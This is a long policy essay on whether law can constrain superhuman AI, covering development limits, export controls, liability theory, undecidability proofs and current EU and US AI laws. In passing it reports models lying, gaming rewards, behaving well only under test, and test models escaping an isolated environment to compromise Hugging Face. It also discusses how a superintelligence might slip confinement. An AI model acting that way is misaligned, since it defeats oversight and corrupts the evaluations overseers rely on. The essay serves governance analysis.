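# Can law constrain superhuman AI, or must its development be restricted? The argument and the export-control model

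## What is the argument, and what does it take for granted?

Superhuman AI, often called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they want to build it, and researchers, campaigners and lawmakers disagree about how governments should respond. Some think governments can regulate it much as they regulate cars or medicines, by setting conditions for its sale and use and punishing those who break them. Others think such conditions would fail against a system far more capable than the people enforcing them, so governments must restrict its development. Still others find the ordinary rules too weak but do not want a ban. One existing model for a restriction shared between countries is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods (those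 with both civilian and military uses) and license their export.

Definitions of superhuman AI vary, and the differences would matter in a statute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues define it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 is broader. It covers AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, and also any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A system that was good only at designing pathogens might meet that second test. A summary of the bill quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill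 to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives a still lower threshold, covering systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

### From research to release

Modern AI systems consist largely of numbers called weights. As Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human*, a large model has billions or trillions of them, and training adjusts them repeatedly so that the model scores better on the tasks its developers have chosen. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

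Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. A law that bans or licenses training above a set amount uses a compute threshold. Such a threshold is only a rough guide to a model's ability. The same draft agreement cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same ability three years later with one twenty-seventh of the operations.

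Development of an AI system begins with research, in which staff look for better algorithms and try them out at small scale. Training then produces the model's weights. The developer next tests the model, partly for dangerous abilities, and may already be using it for real work inside the company, such as writing software for its successor. This internal use is called internal deployment. Release, or simply deployment, gives customers or the public access, usually through the company's servers. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download the weights.

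Deployment rules apply at the end of this sequence. They set conditions for release, impose duties towards users and assign liability for harm, and they affect earlier stages only by requiring tests before release. A development limit forbids creating a system or requires a licence to create one, so it applies from the beginning, whether or not anyone ever sells the system. Testing and internal deployment happen between these two points, and a rule about products on the market can easily miss them.

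*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, covers that middle stretch. Crash tests suit cars because cars mostly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may secretly misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training. Events in 2026 supported part of this argument. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

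The stages also do not always happen in order. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* notes that some systems keep learning after release, so the results of earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

An export licence is required for a different event, the crossing of a border. A government publishes a control list, which defines sensitive items by their technical parameters. A firm that wants to send a listed item abroad applies to a government department, stating what the item is, who will receive it and what it will be used for. Officials then grant the licence, refuse it or add conditions. The US government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China on these terms, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The law may also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the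 country as an export (a "deemed export"). But a company that trains a model in its own country, on its own chips and with staff who are all citizens, exports nothing and needs no licence. Anyone who wants to use export controls to limit development has to find a way to cover such domestic training.

### The argument in six steps

The case for restricting development can run as follows.

1. Law works by attaching consequences to conduct that people can foresee.
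2. Nobody can foresee the behaviour of superhuman AI well enough for this.
3. Some of the harm it could do would be permanent.
4. Rules on release and use therefore come too late.
5. Governments must therefore limit the building of such systems.
6. One country's limit only moves the work abroad, so the limit must be international.

The argument in this form has no single author. Its advocates defend some of the steps and assume others. The first step belongs more to legal theory than to AI research.

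That first step still leaves a role for law. Fines and prison sentences influence people who anticipate them. A ban on building superhuman AI would rely on this, since it would target executives and engineers who know whether they are about to start a large training run. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies could be forced to dissolve, according to MeriTalk. The argument is therefore that law should be applied to the builders while they still make the decisions.

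The evidence for the claim that superhuman AI would be unpredictable comes from present systems. Aguirre calls AI "inherently unpredictable" because a system that learns how to reach a goal may reach it by means its makers never considered. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can say with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training, and that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. But regulation can work even when nobody fully understands the thing being regulated. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism is poorly understood because trials support their use. To conclude that regulation of AI would fail, the argument must also claim that trials of AI would mislead. The Centre for Future Generations supports this claim by arguing that a capable enough model could recognise a test and behave well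 until it was over. The centre sees early signs of this in existing models, but any estimate of how far the problem would grow in a superhuman system is extrapolation.

Unpredictability is also a problem for the people who cite it, because if nobody can foresee what a system will do, nobody can easily say in advance which training run would produce a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they choose their thresholds, so they set the limit low. They would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 used. Such a cautious limit will stop many harmless systems along with any dangerous ones.

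The third step, that some harm would be permanent, is the most important morally. The MIRI draft separates risks that humanity could probably survive, including large cyberattacks and mass unemployment, from the risk that AI systems permanently disempower humanity or cause its extinction. It reports that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey that it cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. These figures are informed opinions rather than estimates from past cases, and some prominent researchers disagree with the view behind them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation. METR identifies a more modest kind of permanence that does not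 depend on any forecast of extinction. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but as long as the weights exist, somebody may steal them.

The argument then concludes that rules on release and use come too late. If this means only that such rules are insufficient, it is well supported, since the harms METR describes can occur before any release. The stronger claim that such rules are useless goes beyond what these sources say. METR regards testing before deployment as probably necessary, and the Centre for Future Generations calls it necessary but insufficient. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. This practice makes sense only if the later safeguards catch some of what the earlier ones miss.

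### Where a reader can get off

Someone can accept all of this without wanting governments to limit the building of superhuman AI. METR, for example, argues that danger begins before release, but it recommends earlier tests, better forecasts of what a model will be able to do, tighter security for weights and more openness about unreleased systems. It also says that companies should avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle, but its post proposes no general ban. In September 2026, 22 countries backed a similar programme. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations* lists mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents and a possible international institution among the programme's requests. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked in the same month for a slower pace so that work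 on preventing risks could catch up.

The fifth step goes beyond these positions by comparing a development limit with the alternatives. The failure of release rules shows only that one instrument is inadequate. To justify a development limit, one must also hold that it would do better than stronger security, licensing or defensive technology, that officials could draw it around the right systems, and that the losses would be worth accepting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial abilities, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. The nuclear comparison is a fair guide to how much a society should be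 willing to give up for safety, but it does not show whether this agreement would work. They also say in the draft that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement.

"Limit" is also a broad term that can mean a permanent prohibition, a pause with conditions for ending it, a licence for each large training run, or a cap on compute. Aguirre combines caps with strict liability and rules graded by risk, which is quite different from a plain ban.

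The last step, from a national limit to an international one, rests on an estimate of how soon rivals would catch up. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. Someone who accepts that the work would move abroad may still reject all limits, preferring to stay ahead and keep the work at home. Others may support a national limit without waiting for a treaty, because they think six months is worth having or that the law would set an example.

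### Who wants limits, and who does not

The best-known demand for a limit is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and since signed by more than 70,000 people. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. In March 2023 the same institute published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 statement sets no date or technical limit.

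Signing the statement does not commit anyone to the six steps. The text contains no claim about how law works or about work moving abroad, and its second condition has little to do with safety, because a system that scientists agreed was safe would remain forbidden if the public did not want it. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and as a simple requirement for adequate safety measures. The release also presents an American poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence,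 but the poll does not show that, since someone can dislike the absence of regulation without opposing superintelligence itself.

Advocates who go further disagree about how to restrict AI. MIRI's researchers want an agreement led by the United States and China, with limits on training, restrictions on research and inspection of chips. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants to ban superintelligence worldwide while other AI development continues, and he argues that a slowdown would not protect against extinction. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he imagines a coalition of strong countries that ban the technology at home and deter everyone else, without a global regulator. He supports a bill that Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require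 the government to work for an international agreement.

The Sanders–Casar bill combines the two kinds of rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need approval before deployment. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad.

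Fear of losing control of AI does not always lead people to support a ban. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he urged the industry to change course and stop treating superintelligence as inevitable. The renewed demand for a ban came from members of Congress responding to him.

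President Trump opposes limits. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that his government would "encourage" superintelligence and "not rein it in". He was probably speaking of AI in general, because in the same speech he announced that official documents would replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He objected more clearly to shared rules at a summit in China in November, where, VOA reports, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he acknowledged that it had some bad elements and needed watching. MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China to lead the coalition, so the international limit will lack one of its two leading governments for as long as this remains American policy.

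## How does a law change outcomes, and why might superhuman AI escape it?

The case for limiting development starts from the claim that law works by attaching foreseeable consequences to conduct. Suppose a statute forbids factories to dump solvent in rivers, and a court fines the owner if inspectors find solvent in the water. The fine matters mainly because it prevents dumping. An owner who expects fines to cost more than proper disposal will pay for proper disposal, and nobody has to go to court. Legal scholars call this deterrence. It needs a rule, a fair chance of detection, a sanction that hurts, and somebody who can still change course to avoid it. Weakness in one of these makes the others less effective. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, a fine of $1 million deters a calculating owner about as much as a certain fine of $100,000.

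AI adds a link to this chain, because an AI system has no money to lose and cannot go to prison. The law must act on the people who build and run the system, and they must then control it. A factory owner who decides to stop dumping can close a valve, but a developer who decides that its model must not deceive people can only train and test it. The MIRI draft agreement points out that current models still lie to users despite such efforts. A developer could therefore be fully committed to obeying a law without much changing how its system behaves.

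Governments might try to influence the system directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered giving a superintelligence a reason to behave by letting humans control a reward it wants. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) repeats his doubts that this would work, because the system might not trust humans to deliver the reward or might expect them to overlook that it had met its goals. Threats have the same weakness, since they work only if the system believes humans can carry them out.

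### Sanctions stop at what a company owns

A court that awards damages can take only what the offender has. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it could not pay the full amount, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how such a party behaves. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. The paper also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Because the utility can lose only its $100 million, it may build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on running it safely.

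Suppose the law imposes strict liability, so whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* the loss if an accident happens. Society does best at the level of care that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A party that is indifferent to risk and has assets *y*, less than *L*, will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Each extra dollar of care saves this party less than it saves society, so the party takes too little care, and if *y* is low enough it takes none.

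A hypothetical AI project would gain its developer $50 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, twice the gain, so the project should not go ahead. But the developer has $500 billion in assets and cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is only 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. It expects to come out $45 billion ahead, and it proceeds. Liability would stop this developer only if it owned more than $5 trillion or put the chance of disaster above 10%. The $5 billion figure also assumes that a court would always trace the harm to its source. If courts did so half the time, the expected liability would be $2.5 billion.

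Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less than due care, gives a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $4 billion. Under strict liability, this would reduce its expected liability from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, saving less than it spent. Under negligence, if courts treated the precaution as due care, the same spending would remove the full $5 billion, so the developer would take the precaution. It would then go ahead with a project that still carried $50 billion in expected harm, and it would not be liable for any of that harm.

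The judgment-proof problem is real, but it is much older than AI. Shavell's own examples include nightclub fires, spoiled food and drugs with bad side effects, all of which governments deal with by law. The problem also concerns very large harms. A company worth $500 billion can pay for a $1 billion data breach, so the threat of damages should still deter carelessness. For harms beyond a company's means, Shavell's suggested remedies include direct regulation of safety and criminal penalties, since the threat of prison can deter even people with no assets left. Other reforms, such as compulsory insurance, try to repair liability. Kolt (2024) reasons similarly that the case for regulating AI is strong because developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. The judgment-proof problem is therefore a good argument against relying on lawsuits alone, but it does not show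 that regulation would fail too, although Shavell adds that safety rules depend on the regulator's ability to devise good ones.

### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Earlier authors on superhuman AI doubted that any regulator would have that ability. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point at which "our models must be discarded". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

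Vinge also considered whether humans could confine such a system. He asked readers to imagine that captors who think a million times more slowly than they do are holding them in a house. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio one day for the captors lasts about 2,700 years for the prisoner, and a year of litigation lasts a million. Vinge picked the ratio for illustration, and nothing in the essay shows that a real system would reach it. He expected rules built into the system's own mind to fail for a commercial reason: rules strict enough to be safe would make the system less able, and competition would favour the versions without them. (He thought no better of legal bans, which he expected to hand the lead to somebody else.)

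Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn this intuition into a proof. If a person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions. The proof rules out only predicting every decision, and some may still be easy to predict. Even a weak chess player can predict that a champion will take an undefended queen. Someone can also predict a decision without being able to reach it alone. For example, an engineer with a copy of the system could put it in the same situation and see what it decides. Yampolskiy accepts that people can forecast such a system's behaviour better than chance, and he concludes that unpredictability rules out perfectly safe AI but leaves room for safer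 AI.

Chess also shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the moves leading to it are not. A spectator who knows only the rules can be nearly certain that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, but can't predict the grandmaster's next move. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, which mastered Go, similarly did not know what their systems would do on each turn, but knew that the systems would try to win.

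Most law requires lawmakers to foresee a kind of harm, but not how it will happen. A homicide statute doesn't list methods of killing. In many legal systems, a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does, however it escaped. Building codes require fire exits although nobody knows where a fire will start. Strict liability and safety standards are useful because lawmakers don't have to predict particular accidents to write them. This is the best reply to the argument from unpredictability, since it means that our inability to foresee what a superhuman system will do is not enough to show that nobody can regulate it.

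The reply has limits, though, because the spectator's forecast depends on knowing what the grandmaster wants and that the contest will stay on the board. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discusses the second condition in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He observes that a novice facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do in the game, but does know that it will not reach out and upset the board. A system that can write to people, move money and run software has no such limit on where it can act. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that human psychology is an especially bad case, since it is complicated and people have often been surprised by new ways of exploiting it. He also quotes the claim that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, even though the people of both had the same kind of brain.

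Bostrom argued in reply to Vinge that people could predict a good deal about a world with superintelligence from the values of those who build it. That would help regulators anticipate a system's goals if developers could reliably give it the values they choose. If developers cannot, regulators can confidently predict only that the system will achieve its goals, whatever they are. Where those goals conflict with the regulators' aims, the chess case implies that the regulators will lose.

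Michael Nielsen, another of Vinge's critics, proposed using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. This approach may be more useful to a legislator, because any AI system, however clever, needs processors and electricity, and officials can regulate those without predicting what it will think.

Deterrence also depends on the developer being able to estimate its chance of causing harm and knowing which precautions would lower it. Yampolskiy quotes the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, who thinks unpredictable algorithms make it very unlikely that law can properly encourage or deter particular effects. This claim is too strong for strict liability, under which a developer needs to know only the overall odds of harm. But superhuman AI has no record like the decades of flights from which insurers know the odds of an air crash. Suppose the developer in the earlier hypothetical project had unlimited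 assets. If it puts the chance of disaster at 1%, it expects to pay $100 billion and abandons the project. A rival that sincerely puts the chance at 0.1% expects to pay $10 billion and builds. So when several companies can build the same dangerous system, whether liability prevents it depends on the most optimistic company's estimate of the risk.

### A proof that no general test for harm exists

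Alfonseca and colleagues argue mathematically that a regulator cannot avoid forecasting by examining a program before anyone runs it. Their argument uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. The rest of the proof shows that a perfect test for harm would provide such a procedure.

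1. Assume that a checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I* for which you would like to know whether *T* finishes.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world so that this part can hurt nobody. If *T* finishes, the new program then carries out an instruction that does harm humans.
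4. The new program harms humans if *T* finishes, and never gets as far as the harmful instruction if *T* runs for ever.
5. Give the new program to the checker. If the checker reports harm, *T* finishes. If it reports no harm, *T* runs for ever.
6. The checker has now solved the halting problem for *T* and *I*, and it could do so for any other pair. Since this is impossible, the checker cannot exist.

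These steps don't depend on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce it afterwards by assuming that a superintelligent program could run any other program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world. From this they conclude that nobody could compute whether to let it act. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result from harm to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem also implies that no general procedure could determine whether a program is superintelligent.

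The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must be right about all possible programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the halting result does not rule out an algorithm that gives the answer for some inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) builds on this point. It accepts that nobody can settle the question for an arbitrary AI, and proposes that engineers instead assemble systems from components with proven properties, in ways that preserve those properties, and ensure that every system stops after a limited number of steps.

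A simple neural network already meets part of this requirement, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. In principle, an inspector could test all 2ⁿ possible inputs of *n* bits. But an input of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values, far too many to test. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A second program checks each answer the network produces, and if it rejects the answer, the system returns a harmless substitute.

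Somebody still has to write the judge, the program that recognises harmful answers, and Melo and colleagues identify this as the main practical obstacle. They also warn that an agent, a model that runs in a loop and acts on its own results, loses the guarantee unless its designers force it to stop. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of building superhuman AI. Engineers mathematically verify programs for critical tasks such as train scheduling, but only very restricted kinds of programs, whereas people want superhuman AI for open-ended problems such as epidemics and poverty.

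*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint, extends the objection to systems that can rewrite themselves. It accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though perhaps not in practice. But if the system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine from today's certificate whether the next version will be safe. The certificate remains valid only if the system has stopped changing. This result, too, is about fully general procedures, and it suggests requiring developers to obtain new approval after every substantial change. The theorem does not address whether a developer could enforce that rule on a system determined to modify itself, which is a question of security.

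This dispute may matter less for law than it appears to. Regulators normally accept good trials rather than demand proof, as they do with medicines, knowing that some people will still be harmed. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee, confident for all practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but say computability theory cannot settle that question. The Centre for Future Generations raised the serious worry about testing, which is that a capable model might behave well only while it is being tested, and that worry would apply even if the halting problem had a solution.

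### Rules that rely on proxies

These theorems don't cover simple facts about how a program is made. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of a program's length, which anyone can check, whatever the program does. Officials can likewise check how much compute a developer used for training. But a compute threshold restricts compute only as a measurable proxy for danger, and lawmakers have a long record of choosing such proxies badly.

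*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows the term "misspecification" from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. The program instead scored more by driving in tight circles through the same bonuses, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. A law is similarly misspecified when its measurable terms do not serve its purpose. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart's famous example of a rule against vehicles in a park shows how easily this happens. The rule needlessly excludes electric cars if its aim is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, and it fails to stop someone from carrying in a speaker if its aim is to keep out loud music.

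Real cases have had larger consequences. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a circuit. The treaty did not apply, because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round once. When Congress regulated digital recording in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, it assumed that digital tape would become the main way to record at home, and it excluded recordings on computer hard drives. Record companies later sued the maker of an early MP3 player, and a federal appeals court found that the act did not cover the device. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it passed a law that defined driverless cars so broadly that it also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to replace it.

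The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American control on supercomputer exports. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As commercial computers improved, officials raised the export threshold, which reached 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, which made any limit on single machines nearly pointless. The government kept the measure until 2006.

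President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that a threshold like this will cover more and more harmless projects as computing gets cheaper, and will miss dangerous systems as better algorithms let developers build them with fewer operations. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

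Superhuman AI would probably make this worse, because both the developer and the system could be working against the measure. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser and colleagues (2026) write that companies now organise entire development processes around performance on tests and safety audits, and that measures degrade when people optimise for them. The usual remedy is to replace each degraded test with a better one, which they consider too piecemeal. In the boat race, a very simple program found a gap that its designers had missed. A system that outperformed lawyers at reading statutes would presumably find more gaps, although this is an inference from weak systems to much stronger ones.

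A crude proxy can still be worth having. Some people drive dangerously at 50 miles an hour and others safely at 60, but a speed limit of 55 is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Legislators can also state a rule's purpose in its text so that courts interpret the proxy in that light, require regular reviews, and let an agency update the figures quickly. Or they can do without a proxy, as in the Sherman Act, the basis of American antitrust law, which forbids combinations in restraint of trade. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common belief that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid new legislation. Old, general duties such as reasonable care at least cannot go out of date the way the law on digital tape did, because they name no technology.

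None of this favours development limits over other rules. Both a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and a duty to test models above 10²⁶ FLOP rely on compute as a proxy. A bad proxy may weaken a ban less, because lawmakers can set the threshold very low. But training methods that need less compute would still make the ban less effective, and each cut to the threshold in response would bring more ordinary computing under it.

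### When no court is left

Governments can usually fix misspecified rules. Nevada rewrote its statute, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a better ban on orbital missiles. Governments learn much of what they know from failure. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and that Congress passed the Dodd–Frank financial reforms only after unemployment had peaked at 10%. They argue that such a response may come too late for a system that exceeds general human intelligence.

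Deterrence weakens even before any disaster happens. If the 1% catastrophe in the invented example would also destroy the courts, the developer's expected liability is zero instead of $5 billion. Larger assets or compulsory insurance would not change this, because nobody would be left to claim. Fear for their own lives must deter executives somewhat, even without a statute. But each executive would lose only one of some eight billion lives at stake, and might receive a large share of the profit. If executives also believe that a rival will run the same risk anyway, they may think that holding back would hardly improve their own chances of survival.

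Law can act before harm occurs. Police fine drivers for speeding whether or not they hit anyone. Mark and Scher describe several regimes that require approval in advance. An aircraft maker needs one certificate for a design and another to manufacture it. American drug regulators follow a product in stages, from laboratory research to monitoring after sale, and the builder of a nuclear reactor must meet separate requirements for construction and operation. Mark and Scher consider the same method for AI, with approval required to train a model, release its weights or offer access through a company's servers. A regulator can refuse any of these while the courts still function. Law can therefore still help prevent irreversible harm, though the prospect of such harm is a strong reason not to rely on punishment afterwards.

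Regulators need standards to approve systems in advance, and they have derived many of their existing standards from accidents. Investigators could examine the wreckage of 1956 because the disaster was limited and did not involve them. Incidents such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by models under test provide some similar evidence for AI, but they involve weaker systems than the ones that cause the most concern. A regulator of superhuman AI would have to extrapolate from that evidence and be right the first time. Anyone who thinks this is too difficult will want the regulator to refuse every application to train such a system, which amounts to a ban on developing it.

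## Do the laws now in force reach AI before it is released?

Several of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States impose duties before release, and California's law applies as soon as a company starts a large enough training run. But none of them requires developers to get permission before training a model, so regulators cannot use these laws to refuse permission for a dangerous one.

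The Centre for Future Generations described the first wave of AI policy, including the EU AI Act, as an effort to make products safe before companies deploy them widely. It urged governments to step in earlier and decide which systems are too risky to develop at all. That description of the first wave fits the EU act better than the later American state laws.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Models it applies to | Duties before release | What the authority can do |
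|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026 | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission of large models; assess and reduce serious risks | Demand documents, evaluate models, request a recall, impose fines |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on internal use and on serious incidents | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
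| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | Similar to California's, plus registration | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California | Similar to California's, plus a filed statement and a yearly audit | As in New York, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file |
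| Executive Order 14409 (US federal) | In force since June 2026 | Models that officials designate for their cyber abilities | None; developers may offer early access | Nothing without the developer's consent |

### Europe exempts development, but perhaps not internal use

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts an AI system or model on the market or into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers about the act, confirms this. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, takes the exclusion to cover both the first, largest stage of training and the later stages that refine a model. On this reading, the act would not apply while a company in Brussels trained a very dangerous model.

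But a company can put a system into service without customers, because the act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a company does this when it starts using its own unreleased system for real work. Internal use can last a long time. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

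The act's wording covers internal use less clearly for models than for systems. A system is a model together with the software that lets somebody use it. Putting a system into service brings it under the act, but for a general-purpose model the article on scope mentions only placing it on the market. To close this gap, Pistillo relies on a passage in the act's preamble, under which a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. He adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the act would then cover a company's internal use of narrow AI tools but exempt its internal use of the most capable models.

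This is a reasonable argument, but it depends heavily on the preamble, which courts may use to interpret a binding article but not to override it. Pistillo calls the question open, and the act never expressly mentions internal deployment. The words "in the Union" are another difficulty. If a company in San Francisco uses an unreleased model only to write code for its successor, and nobody in Europe has access to it, the company is not using the system in the Union. The act also applies where a system's output is used in the Union, but a regulator would have to show that the code, or the successor built with it, counts as such an output.

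A second exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers AI that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A company might claim this exclusion for a model that helps design better models. Pistillo thinks the claim would usually fail, because the act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He borrows a test from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research means work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, building a deliberately flawed model to study how it fails would count as scientific research, but using a model to improve a company's next commercial release would not.

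The analogy does not bind a court, and EU data-protection law supports the opposite reading. Pistillo notes that "scientific research" has a broad meaning in that law, which includes technological development and privately funded work. A company seeking the exemption would presumably cite that law.

The act is stricter about large models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Companies plan their training runs, so this duty can arise before training ends. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. Companies may sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code, this work continues throughout the model's life, including development before it reaches the market. Signatories also agree to proceed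 with development only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable.

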